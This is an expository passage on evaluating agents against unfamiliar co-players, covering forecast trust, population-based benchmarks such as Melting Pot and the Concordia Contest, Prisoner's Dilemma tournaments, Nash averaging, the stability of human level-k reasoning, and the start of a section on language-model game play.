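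The protection limits what the rules can achieve. If the item is worth 20 to the seller and 40 to the buyer, any price in between would benefit both, but they won't trade if the rules set the price at 50. The rule-setter still needs to know roughly how common different valuations are to choose a good price. A designer who controls only one agent usually has to accept the rules as they are.

### How much to trust a forecast

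Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, study an agent that has a forecast of its co-player's type but doesn't know how reliable the forecast is. The forecast may come from data about a different population, the co-player may have changed, or the true type may not match any on the list. They measure two losses, both relative to the best response to the true type:

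- the *missed opportunity* is the largest loss when the forecast is right;
- the *risk* is the largest loss when the forecast may be wrong by any amount.

In matching pennies, let the agent win 1 point if the coins match and lose 1 if they don't. Tossing a fair coin is safe, because it earns 0 on average whatever the co-player does. Suppose the agent forecasts that the co-player will always show heads. With probability λ it follows this forecast and shows heads, and otherwise it tosses a coin. If the forecast is right, the agent earns λ on average, which falls short of the best possible payoff of 1 by 1 − λ. If the co-player always shows tails instead, the agent earns −λ on average and falls short by 1 + λ, so the two shortfalls add up to 2 whatever the value of λ.

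No strategy can avoid this. Suppose an agent expects heads and wants to earn within 1 − λ of the best possible payoff if it is right. It must then show heads with a probability of at least (1 + λ)/2. If the co-player shows tails instead, the agent earns at most −λ, which is at least 1 + λ below the best possible payoff.

Li and colleagues extend this to other one-round games. In a fair game where the largest possible payoff is α and the co-player may use any strategy, an agent can limit its missed opportunity to (1 − λ)α and its risk to (1 + λ)α. They prove that in some games no strategy does better. Some games involve no such trade-off. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, defecting is the best response to every co-player, so both losses are zero.

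For the safe part of the mixture, Li and colleagues use the strategy with the best worst case. This works in matching pennies but not in the running example, where that strategy is Always Defect. Suppose an agent has a forecast of which of the three co-players it will face. If it trusts the forecast completely, it has no missed opportunity, and a risk of 17 points if the forecast is Always Cooperate but the co-player is Tit for Tat. Mixing in Always Defect wouldn't reduce that risk, and would make the agent lose points when the forecast is Tit for Tat and is correct.

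The random mixture that minimises the largest regret is a better safe policy here. If the agent follows the forecast with probability λ and uses that mixture otherwise, its losses are as follows.

| Trust in the forecast (λ) | Missed opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 17 |

Trusting the forecast more reduces missed opportunities but increases risk. To choose λ, the designer needs some idea of how often the forecast is right, which is itself a probability about co-players.

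Li and colleagues also prove upper limits on risk for long games in which the situation changes from round to round, but these limits are much looser than for short games. If each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the limit is more than 100 times the largest payoff from a single round, although no agent could lose more than 20 times that payoff. The researchers also simulate a long game based on records of elephant movements, in which a defender protects the herd from six types of poacher. A designer can use the simulations to see how much trust helps against particular co-players, but can't rely on the limits as a guarantee.

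## Tests that average over many co-players

When researchers let an agent play with many co-players and report its average score, they are estimating an expected payoff. If a test draws game *g* and co-player θ with probability P(g, θ), and U(π; g, θ) is what policy π earns there, the average approaches

Σ P(g, θ) · U(π; g, θ).

Every such test therefore uses a distribution over types, even if its designers never wrote one down. It also uses a distribution over games, and either distribution can determine which agent ranks first. For example, over ten rounds against the five programs from the previous section, three of which always cooperate, Always Defect averages 2.8 points more than Tit for Tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 9.4 points less in the Stag Hunt. Always Defect therefore scores higher overall only if more than 77% of the games are Prisoner's Dilemmas.

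### Drawing tasks and teammates

Stone and colleagues, who gave the example of the rescue robots, proposed a procedure for deciding which of two agents is the better partner for strangers. It needs a set of tasks and a pool of possible teammates, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a task at random.
2. Draw a team from the pool that can be expected to reach a minimum score on the task.
3. Remove one member of the team at random.
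4. Put each of the two candidates in the empty place in turn, and add the team's score to that candidate's total.

The candidate with the higher total is the better team player for these tasks and this pool. Both candidates face the same draws, so neither benefits from an easier set of teammates. The minimum score keeps out hopeless teams, so the test doesn't show how a candidate copes with incompetent partners.

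Insa Cabrera (2016), in *Towards a Universal Test of Social Intelligence*, turned the same idea into a definition. An agent's social intelligence is its expected performance over a set of environments, in which other agents fill the remaining places. The places belong to teams, and a *line-up* specifies which agent fills each place. In simplified notation, the social intelligence of π is

Σ w(μ) · Σ w(ℓ | μ) · R(π; μ, ℓ),

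where μ is an environment, ℓ is a line-up for it, R is the agent's average reward, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The definition leaves the environments, the other agents and the weights open, so two people can both accept it and still rank the same agents in opposite orders. Insa Cabrera adds criteria for judging whether a particular test is suitable, such as whether an agent's rewards depend on what the others do. A test that fails this criterion measures how well an agent acts alone.

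An early comparison shows how much the ranking can depend on what the test counts as success. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, tested five algorithms that had mostly faced copies of themselves before:

- JAL estimates how often each co-player takes each action and responds to that.
- CJAL does the same but also considers how the co-players' actions vary with its own.
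- WOLF-PHC gradually adjusts its own action probabilities, and does so faster when it seems to be losing.
- RegMat moves towards actions that it regrets not having taken.
- NashQ learns everyone's payoffs and plays its part in a Nash equilibrium, whatever the others do.

The researchers paired the algorithms in the 78 two-player games that Albrecht and colleagues later used to compare priors. In 21 of these games, both players prefer the same outcome to all others. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds. For the third part, the researchers generated 500 random three-player games, drew two teammates for each game from the same five algorithms, and had every algorithm play as the third player, a procedure they adapted from Stone and colleagues.

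In the 57 games with conflict and in the random games, no algorithm earned significantly more than any other. Over all three parts, CJAL most often reached a result where no player could do better without another doing worse (84.6% of matches), but it reached a Nash equilibrium least often (86.9%). RegMat reached an equilibrium most often (91.1%). Albrecht and Ramamoorthy concluded that there was no clear winner, and that the best algorithm depends on which kind of result a team wants.

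The 78 games include no two that differ only in the order of the actions or players, so no game is counted twice. They did not apply a similar rule to the algorithms, although CJAL extends JAL and the two performed almost identically in the games without conflict. The ranking of the algorithms also depends on how the games are weighted. NashQ earned slightly more than CJAL in both sets of two-player games, so a test with only those games would have put NashQ ahead. It earned slightly less in the random games, and with equal weight on the three sets, CJAL came first by about 0.01 percentage points. That difference is meaningless, but a table of averages would still put one of them first. None of the five algorithms uses a neural network, so the study doesn't show how later learning agents would rank.

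### Residents and visitors

Each scenario in *Melting Pot*, a collection of tests that Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines two parts that a designer can vary. The *substrate* is the game, including its rules and what the players can see. The *background population* is the set of co-players, whom the tested agent has not met before. Because the two are separate, researchers can change the co-players without changing the game.

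A scenario also specifies how many players are copies of the tested agent and how many are background players. Copies of the tested agent are the majority in *resident* mode and the minority in *visitor* mode.

The choice of mode can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are four players, and each pair plays ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In resident mode, three of the players are copies of the tested agent, and in visitor mode, only one is. The table shows the tested agent's average score per match.

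| Mode and background population | Tit for Tat | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Resident, Always Cooperate | 30 | 20 |
| Resident, Always Defect | 23 | 10 |
| Visitor, Always Cooperate | 30 | 40 |
| Visitor, Always Defect | 9 | 10 |

Tit for Tat wins both resident scenarios, and Always Defect wins both visitor scenarios. Residents mostly meet copies of themselves, and defectors do badly against each other. So the distribution over co-players depends on the tested agent, as it did when cooperative programs refused to play with a defector. Resident mode is a good test for an agent that many people will use in the same place, but it overstates the value of cooperating with copies if the agent will usually be the only one of its kind.

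The NeurIPS 2024 Concordia Contest applied this design to agents built on language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe the contest in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all using the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the surrounding program, which manages the model's memory and chooses the questions to prompt it with before it acts. Another language model acted as game master and determined the effects of the agents' stated actions.

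In the five substrates, merchants haggled over fruit, friends chose a pub, workers decided whether to strike, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants in a reality show played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. The organisers wrote the background players to follow familiar human patterns, including naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. Teams could practise on public scenarios for two months, but the organisers ranked the final agents on 14 held-out scenarios.

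The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Average scores were low in most scenarios but close to 0.9 in one. The expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination or following conventions. Several teams reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, which suggests that the teams had fitted their agents to those co-players and situations.

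The five best agents and the baseline then played with one another. The main ranking in both phases used Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses in pairwise comparisons into points. The organisers also ranked the first-phase results in four other ways, most of which treat them as votes on which agent is better.

| Agent | First phase, Elo | First phase, range over all five methods | Final phase, Elo |
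|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1st | 1st–2nd | 6th |
| FluffyAgent | 2nd | 1st–5th | 2nd |
| Super Agent | 3rd | 1st–6th | 4th |
| CGCal | 4th | 2nd–13th | 1st |
| Loss Aversion Agent | 5th | 5th–6th | 3rd |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16th | 14th–17th | 5th |

MegaMind, which chose among several ready-made personalities according to its co-players' behaviour, came first or second in the first phase under every method. When its co-players were the other finalists, it came last by Elo and fourth under three of the voting methods. CGCal, which looked for common ground while still pursuing its own profit, won the final under all four methods the organisers applied.

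Some of the movement in the rankings could be chance, because the first-phase ratings of the top five lay within 26 points of each other, which corresponds to the best winning about 54% of its comparisons with the fifth. The final gap between CGCal and MegaMind was larger, at 128 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 68%. The result at least shows that coming first when playing with the organisers' co-players was a poor guide to coming first among the strongest entries.

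The organisers chose the co-players in the first phase, and mostly chose scenarios that reward cooperation. They included some uncooperative populations, but an agent with a good average might still do badly in a market full of exploiters. Their rules disqualified teams whose entries overlapped significantly, which limited deliberate duplicates. Two teams still built agents around loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than equal gains, and finished 5th and 18th. Some entrants designed agents for the test's population structure. One tried to detect copies of itself so that it could cooperate with them, and another switched strategies between resident and visitor scenarios.

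These results date from late 2024. Much more capable models have appeared since, so 0.426 does not show how well current language models cooperate with strangers. The order of the entries might also change with a different model, because a program that makes up for a small model's poor memory or planning could be useless to a larger one. Smith and colleagues list their use of a single model as a limitation.

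### Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments

The longest record of such tests comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In Axelrod's two tournaments, each entry played against all the others, so the entrants determined the distribution over co-players. Tit for Tat won both tournaments, and many people concluded that it was a good general policy. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed data from the first tournament and found that Tit for Tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion for winning and the payoffs.

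The last two both matter in the running example. If the three co-players are equally common, Tit for Tat averages 23 points and Always Defect 21. But the example gives 4 points for exploiting a cooperator, and tournaments usually give 5, which raises Always Defect's average to 24.7 and leaves Tit for Tat's at 23. If the organisers counted matches won instead of points, Tit for Tat would score zero, because it never defects more often than its opponent and so can't win a match.

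Entrants can also manipulate the distribution of co-players. In a 2004 tournament, a team from Southampton University submitted 60 of the 233 entries. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) reports that these programs could recognise each other and colluded to raise the score of one of them. Three of the team's programs took the top places. Their success depended on how many allies they met, so we can't expect any of them to do as well if entered alone.

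Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, drew tournament entrants at random to avoid depending on one set of entries. They used 195 strategies from a public software library. For each of about 11,400 trials, they drew between 3 and 195 of these strategies and ran four tournaments with them: a standard one with a fixed number of rounds, one in which actions sometimes flipped by mistake, one in which each round might be the last, and one with both complications. They measured a strategy's success in a tournament by the share of its rivals that finished ahead of it, so 0 means first and 1 means last, and took the median over all its tournaments.

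Tit for Tat's median rank in standard tournaments was 0.34, meaning that about a third of its rivals typically finished ahead of it. Most winners of earlier tournaments did not make the top 15. Ten of the top 15 strategies in standard tournaments came from one project, which had trained them with machine learning. In most kinds of tournament, the winners cooperated about as often as the average entrant. If matching the average is what makes a strategy successful, the right amount of cooperation depends on who else has entered.

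Glynatsi and colleagues concluded that, with a few exceptions, no strategy performs well in every kind of tournament. One exception in their tables is Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05, a strategy trained in games with mistakes, which came second or fourth in all four kinds. They suggest that training with mistakes produces strategies that generalise better, as it does elsewhere in machine learning.

The results changed a lot with the range of settings. In the 2020 version of the study, Glynatsi and Knight drew the probability of a mistake and the probability that a round is the last from the whole range between 0 and 1, and ranked the strategies over that range. The 2024 version concentrates on probabilities of up to 0.1, which are more common.

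| Tournament | Best strategy, any probability | Best strategy, probability up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions may flip | Grumpy | DBS |
| Each round may be the last | Fortress4 | Evolved FSM 16 |

When the probability of mistakes is high, a strategy mostly does the opposite of what its author intended, which favoured strategies such as Grumpy. DBS, which is designed to cope with occasional mistakes, was not in the top 15 over the whole range of mistake probabilities. When the probability of stopping after each round is 0.5, a match lasts only two rounds on average, so there is little time to retaliate. Always Defect came second over the whole range of stopping probabilities, but it dropped out of the top 15 when the range was limited to probabilities up to 0.1, where matches average at least ten rounds.

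Drawing the fields at random shows that a ranking doesn't depend on a few particular entries, but not that it would hold in a pool with different proportions, because every field is a sample from the same 195 strategies. The people who wrote the library's programs, many of them game theorists, determined what that pool contains. Since each strategy has the same chance of entering, a group of ten similar programs gets ten times the weight of a single one. The library included six versions of a strategy called Retaliate, and two pairs of strategies turned out to be identical under different names. Two duplicates among 195 strategies hardly affect the ranking, but large groups of similar strategies might.

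The trained strategies had a further advantage because they had practised against many of the programs they later met in the test. Their success therefore shows that training works well when the test co-players resemble the training co-players. The Concordia Contest gives stronger evidence about performance against unfamiliar co-players, because it held some co-players back for the test.

### Nash averaging

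*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to choose the weights so that copies have no effect. The method, called *Nash averaging*, takes the weights from an imaginary game between two players. One player chooses an agent to make the score as high as possible, and the other chooses a task to make it as low as possible. The second player's equilibrium probabilities become the weights on the tasks, and each agent's rating is its average score under those weights. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly.

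In this example, the tasks are the three familiar co-players in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where exploiting a cooperator earns 4 points. The table shows each entered agent's regret, in points lost.

| Entered agent | Against Always Cooperate | Against Always Defect | Against Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Tit for Tat | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The player who chooses the co-player wants the loss to be large. If this player always chose Tit for Tat, the other could avoid any loss by entering Tit for Tat, and if it always chose Always Cooperate, the other could do so by entering Always Defect. In equilibrium, the player choosing the co-player picks Always Cooperate with probability 17/27 and Tit for Tat with probability 10/27, and never picks Always Defect. Each agent then loses an average of 170/27 (about 6.3) points, so Nash averaging rates them equally.

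If Always Cooperate is listed three times, the plain average switches from ranking Tit for Tat higher to ranking Always Defect higher, as it did with the five programs. Under Nash averaging, the three copies share the probability of 17/27, and both ratings stay at 6.3. The same happens with a program that cooperates in every round but the last, because both agents lose exactly as much against it as against Always Cooperate.

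Converting the scores to losses makes the columns comparable. With the original points, the second player would always choose Always Defect as the co-player, because both agents score least against it. The rating would then depend only on that co-player, and Always Defect would be the higher-rated agent, with 10 points to the other agent's 9.

Treating copies equally has a drawback. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) object in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* that the method may rate agents on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. Suppose a third team enters an agent that always cooperates. It loses 10 points against Always Cooperate, 10 against Always Defect and none against Tit for Tat. Its rating is 6.3, the same as Tit for Tat's, although it earns 9 points less against Always Defect. This difference doesn't affect the rating because Always Defect has a weight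 of zero.

The weights also depend on which agents take part. Adding the new cooperative agent doesn't change them, which fits Balduzzi and colleagues' claim that weak agents don't bias the results. But suppose the third team instead enters an agent that plays Tit for Tat for five rounds and then defects. It loses 5 points against Always Cooperate, 1 against Always Defect and 7 against Tit for Tat. This makes it a good compromise, and the second player has to adjust to it.

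| | Without the third agent | With the third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on Always Cooperate | 63% | 58% |
| Weight on Tit for Tat | 37% | 42% |
| Average loss of Always Defect | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Average loss of Tit for Tat | 6.3 | 5.8 |

Tit for Tat is now ahead of Always Defect, although neither has played another match. A new entrant can't change the order of two other agents under a plain average over fixed co-players. A designer choosing between two agents may reasonably object that the choice should not depend on a third agent that nobody will deploy.

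Redundant tests also waste computation, and Nash averaging does not prevent this if researchers have already run them all. To find the best agents with fewer runs, *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) adapts Nash averaging and several voting methods to a setting where the evaluation program decides during the test which agents to try on which tasks next. The people who design the test must still decide which tasks and co-players should be available.

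Lanctot and colleagues also object that a method that ignores copies cannot give important tasks more weight. This matters most to a designer who knows something about future co-players. If three in five of the programs an agent will meet always cooperate, the test should include three copies of Always Cooperate. The plain average then correctly favours Always Defect, while Nash averaging still rates the two equally.

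## Whether human player types carry over between games

A designer whose agent will meet people has to learn from observation how common each type of person is, often in a different game from the one the agent will play. Observations from a different game help only if people who share a type in that game also behave alike in the agent's game. Economists have mostly tested this with types defined by how many steps of reasoning a player does about the other players.

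### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

In a well-known guessing game, a large group of players each pick a number between 0 and 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Someone who thinks the others choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. Someone who expects everyone else to pick 33 will pick 22, and someone who expects everyone else to pick 22 will pick 15. With more steps of this reasoning, the choice approaches 0, the only Nash equilibrium.

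The *level-k* model turns these steps into types. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others. For every *k* above 0, a level-*k* player believes that everyone else is one level lower and chooses the best response to that. In the guessing game, level-1 players therefore choose 33, level-2 players choose 22 and level-3 players choose 15.

In the *cognitive hierarchy* model, which Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed in 2004, a player believes that the others are spread over all the lower levels. The levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution with an average of λ, and a level-*k* player gives each lower level *l* the probability

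(λˡ / l!) / Σ (λʲ / j!),

where the sum runs over *j* from 0 to *k* − 1. If λ is 1.5, a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7. A level-3 player guesses 23.9. Someone who guesses 24 is thus closest to level 2 in the first model and to level 3 in the second.

Both models depend on what level 0 does, because it affects all the higher levels. Researchers usually assume that a level-0 player chooses every option with equal probability. Many think that no real player does this and that level 0 exists only in level-1 players' beliefs about other players. If level-0 players guessed 70 on average instead of 50, level 1 would guess 47 and level 2 would guess 31, so a person who guessed 31 would be classified as level 2 instead of roughly level 1. A researcher who could choose level 0's behaviour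 after seeing the data could make the model fit almost anything.

Describing players by level ends the regress of beliefs about beliefs, because each player is assumed to be sure that the others reason less. A level differs from a policy type because the same level leads to different actions in different games. If people kept the same level across games, a designer could measure a person's level in one game and calculate what they would do in any other.

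### Two families of games

Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, tested whether people keep their levels from one game to another. They had 116 students at Ohio State University play four "undercutting" games and six two-player guessing games, and didn't tell them any results until the end.

In the first undercutting game, each player picks a number from 1 to 7. If one player's number is 4 or lower, the other wins $10 from them by picking exactly one less. If it is higher than 4, the other wins the $10 by picking 4. Level 1 players pick 4, level 2 players pick 3, level 3 players pick 2, and anyone who reasons further picks 1, which is also the equilibrium choice.

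In the guessing games, the two players have different ranges and targets. In one game, Row guesses between 100 and 500 and wants to be close to 0.7 times Column's guess, while Column guesses between 300 and 900 and wants to be close to 1.3 times Row's. A level-1 Row expects Column to guess 600, the middle of Column's range, and so guesses 0.7 × 600 = 420. A level-2 Row expects Column to respond to 300, the middle of Row's range, by guessing 1.3 × 300 = 390, and so guesses 0.7 × 390 = 273. A level-3 Row guesses 382, and Row's equilibrium guess is 210.

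The researchers calculated how likely a player's choices would be at each level from 0 to 3, and for a player who always makes the equilibrium choice. They assumed that players sometimes make mistakes, and that mistakes are less likely when they reduce the player's payoff more. They then assigned each player the level that made the player's choices most likely, once for every game and once for each family as a whole. The table shows how often a player had the same level in both of the games or families compared. The last column shows how often this would happen if players drew their levels at random from the overall distribution.

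| Comparison | Same level | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| All undercutting games with all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

39% of players had the same level in all four undercutting games, but only 6% had the same level in all six guessing games. Players' levels in one type of game matched their levels in the other no more often than expected by chance.

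Even the ranking of players by how far they reason didn't carry over between the families of games. Within the undercutting games, two players at different levels kept their order more than three times as often as they swapped it. Between the families, 25.0% of pairs swapped and 22.7% kept their order. The players also took five short tests, including tests of general intelligence and memory, but the results mostly failed to predict their levels.

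### Evidence that types persist

Earlier results looked more favourable. In 1995, Stahl and Wilson estimated the types of 48 people from nine games and checked them against three further games. Georganas and colleagues report that 35 of the 48 counted as stable. But a person counted as stable if their original type had a probability of at least 15% based on their play in the three further games. Stahl and Wilson's model had six types, so if all six were equally common and play in those games carried no information about type, each type would have a probability of about 17%, enough to count as stable.

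A stronger result comes from Chong and colleagues' experiment with 22 games. Camerer told Georganas and colleagues that players' average levels in the first half explained 37% of the variation in their levels in the second half, a correlation of about 0.6. But all 22 games were of a similar kind, so this supports stability within a family of games.

Other researchers have looked for types without assuming levels. In *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016) grouped volunteers by how they behaved over many two-person games. In each round, a player chose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs for exploiting a cooperator and for being exploited varied between rounds, and changing them can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt.

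Neuroscience News' *Human Behavior Study Identifies Four Basic Personality Types* reports four main classes. According to Medical Xpress' *Study suggests a large percentage of people facing a social conflict are motivated by competition* (2016), the largest was the "Envious", with roughly a third of the volunteers. They tended not to cooperate even when refusing reduced their own reward, like a player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma who cares only about finishing ahead. Next came the "Optimists" and "Pessimists", who tended to over- or underestimate what might be driving their partners' behaviour.

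These classes combine preferences with expectations, which suits games like the Stag Hunt, where a player's attitude to the co-player's payoff often doesn't determine the action. They also cover more than one kind of conflict. But all the games had the same two actions, cooperate and defect. The grouping therefore shows regular behaviour within a broad family of games, but not whether an Envious player would be recognisable in an auction or a guessing game.

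### Closely related games

Even within a family of games, the evidence for fixed levels is mixed. *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models* (Cooper, Fatas and colleagues, 2024) looked for changes of level among 224 students, who played four closely related games from each of five classes, again without feedback.

One class is based on the Traveler's Dilemma. Two players each claim between 110 and 200 points, in steps of 10. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but the player who claimed less also gets a bonus, and the other gets a penalty. Each player has their own number, either 20 or 80, which is the size of both their bonus and their penalty.

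A level-1 player thinks all claims are equally likely. He claims 160 or 170 if his own number is 20 and 110 if it is 80, and he ignores his rival's number. A level-2 player expects a level-1 rival and tries to claim 10 less than he does, so she reacts to her rival's number but not to her own. A level-3 player again reacts only to his own number, and so on. Someone with a fixed level above 0 should therefore react to only one of the two numbers, so researchers can detect changes of level without a statistical model.

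In each of the three classes of games where this test works, only about a fifth of the students reacted as a player with a fixed level should, and just one of the 224 did so in all three. The test is strict, because a person with a fixed level can fail it by making a single careless choice. The researchers therefore also fitted a model that allows for mistakes. It put 43% of students in a group that chose a new level for every game, 46% in a group that kept one level within a class but changed between classes, and only about 11% in a group that kept one level throughout.

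Adding the last two groups gives about 57% of students who kept one level within a class. This fits the undercutting games, where players' levels were fairly stable within that family of games but did not predict their levels in the next family.

### One strategy, two levels

All these experiments infer a player's reasoning from their choices, but different reasoning can lead to the same choice. In *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) therefore also asked players what they expected the others to do.

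In the experiment, 394 students at Purdue University played 25 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against changing partners. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. If both players defected, each earned 25 points. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. If both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48, depending on the group. Before each game, each student chose one of ten strategies, including Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Grim. In the first and last games, students also stated how common they thought each strategy was among the other players, and earned more for accurate answers.

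Levels here apply to whole strategies. Every level above 0 would defect in a single round, so studying one round at a time couldn't separate those levels. A level-1 player thinks all ten strategies are equally common and chooses a best response to that mixture. A level-2 player expects only strategies that a level-1 player might choose.

When mutual cooperation earned 32, Always Defect was the best response both to an even mixture of strategies and to a population that always defects. One student who chose it was certain that everyone else would too, which made her level 2. Another expected half the others to always defect and half to retaliate twice for each defection, beliefs that fit neither level 1 nor level 2. Nobody could have told these students apart, or told either of them from a level-1 player, by their strategies alone.

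Few people match a level exactly, so the results depend on an *error tolerance*. With a tolerance of 0.1, a student's strategy may earn up to 10% less than the best response to her stated beliefs. Students are also paid for accurate beliefs, and hers may earn up to 10% less than a perfect forecast would if the others behaved as her level expects. Gill and Rosokha first rescaled both kinds of earnings to run from 0 to 1. If the tolerance is very low, almost nobody fits either level, and if it is very high, almost everyone fits both. They chose the value that put the most students in exactly one level, which was 0.113 for the first game and 0.118 for the last.

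| Student's strategy and beliefs fit | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both levels | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither level | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Even at the tolerance most favourable to a clear classification, only 35% of students fitted exactly one level in the first game, and 40% in the last. Students who fitted both levels can still be assigned to one by lowering the tolerance until only one fits. This gives 41.6% at level 1 and 27.7% at level 2 in the first game, and 28.9% at level 1 and 37.1% at level 2 in the last. The exact shares are therefore not very informative by themselves, but the shift towards level 2 appeared at every tolerance the researchers tried.

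The shift may come from students remembering earlier play rather than learning to reason further. After watching 24 games, a student has good reason to stop believing that all ten strategies are equally common. If many others play roughly as level 1 would, a student who simply remembers what they did will end up with beliefs that look like level 2.

The results also show why a level could be more useful than a policy when payoffs change. Under the broader classification for the first game, 84% of level-2 students chose Always Defect when mutual cooperation earned 32, and none did when it earned 48. But different students played with each set of payoffs, so this doesn't show that any individual would keep the same level.

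### Why levels change

There are at least four explanations for the instability, and they predict different results.

| Explanation | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|
| Measurement noise hides stable levels | Estimates agree more when each uses more games |
| People adjust their effort to the game and co-player | Levels rise with the stakes and against stronger co-players, and stated beliefs change with them |
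| People learn | The same person's level rises with experience, whatever the order of the games |
| The levels were never real | Choices don't follow stated beliefs or payoffs, and agreement stays near chance with more data |

Cooper and colleagues calculate that if everyone had a fixed level and researchers identified it correctly 90% of the time, errors alone would make 41% of people seem to change level at least once over five classes of games. But errors at that rate can't explain the result across the two families. If the errors were independent, at least 81% of players should have been assigned the same level in both families, and only 27.3% were.

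Georganas and colleagues also checked whether using more games per estimate helped. It didn't in their own data, but it did in data from an earlier guessing-game experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford. This check was rough because there were only six guessing games to divide up. A better test would use dozens of games from each family.

Some evidence suggests that people adjust their effort. In Cooper and colleagues' data, players who changed level were more likely to use a higher one when it paid more. In the undercutting games, people made more equilibrium choices against the opponent with the highest test scores than against the one with the lowest. A player who can reason three steps may stop after one because she expects little of her opponent, so a low level doesn't always mean limited ability.

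But players showed no such adjustment to opponents in the guessing games, and neither levels nor test scores predicted who would adjust in the undercutting games. A player's view of others also seems unlikely to change much between four nearly identical games. Cooper and colleagues propose that ambiguity aversion, a dislike of options with unknown odds, could make people change level. Asking players for their beliefs in every game would show whether their expectations change when their levels do.

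Learning from results can't explain the changes in the experiments by Georganas, Cooper and their colleagues, because players saw no results between games. Practice alone might have an effect, since average levels in Chong's experiment were higher in the second half. But if everyone improved equally, their ranking would stay the same, and it changed between the two families of games. Gill and Rosokha gave players feedback, but they compared the share of players at each level at the start and end instead of following individuals.

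The guessing games give the most reason to doubt that the levels are real. When Georganas and colleagues changed the payoffs of one game so that some choices became dominant, very few players chose a dominant strategy and overall behaviour hardly changed. Players who were best responding to their beliefs, whatever those were, would have switched. The estimation method would also typically make level 1 look like the most common type if players guessed at random. A level-1 player is so unsure of the opponent's choice that most mistakes lower the expected payoff only slightly, so the model classifies a wide range of guesses as level 1.

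This doubt doesn't extend to every game, because the agreement in the undercutting games was far above chance. Georganas and colleagues suggest that people have many rules of thumb, and that some games trigger level-k reasoning while others trigger something else. They admit that this idea can explain any result unless someone says in advance which games trigger which rule. They guess that simple payoff tables encourage level-k reasoning, as do instructions that draw attention to best responses. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's players had to pass a test on best responses before playing, and they had the same level in two guessing games 41.9% of the time, compared with 32.3% expected by chance. Cooper and colleagues printed payoff tables for every game, but most of their players still changed level between classes. Payoff tables may therefore encourage level-k reasoning, but they don't seem to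 keep players at the same level.

### Predicting groups and individuals

A model can predict a population's choices even when it can't predict those of individual members. Cooper and colleagues fitted their model to four of five classes of games and used it to predict the fifth. It predicted the overall distribution of choices well because the share of players using each level changed little between classes, even though individuals kept moving between levels. Camerer and colleagues likewise found that using one value of λ for many games lost relatively little accuracy.

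The shares of players at each level don't carry over to every game. In an experiment by Georganas and colleagues, fewer than 1% of players looked like level 0 in one guessing game, but 43% of the same group did in another. A designer can use shares from similar games as a prior for a new game, but should check them against a sample of play from the new game.

A person's level in another family of games adds much less. Of the players whom Georganas and colleagues placed at level 2 in the undercutting games, 52% were at level 1 in the guessing games, compared with 50% of all players. An agent would therefore predict someone's level in the guessing games about as well without having watched them play the undercutting games.

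## Classifying AI agents across settings

AI agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can run the same program through thousands of games and clear its memory between them. Most of the recent work is on language models, which play by reading a written description of the game, the *prompt*, and writing a reply. Researchers have classified these agents by how they play standard games, by properties such as altruism, and by general profiles of their abilities.

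### Five models in six families of games

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five language models play each other in 144 two-player, two-action games. The models were GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Each match lasted ten rounds. The table shows three models' scores, each as a share of what the model would have earned if both players had always acted in its favour.

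| Family of games | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win (the best choices suit both players) | 0.992 | 0.878 | 0.915 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games | 0.871 | 0.838 | 0.731 |
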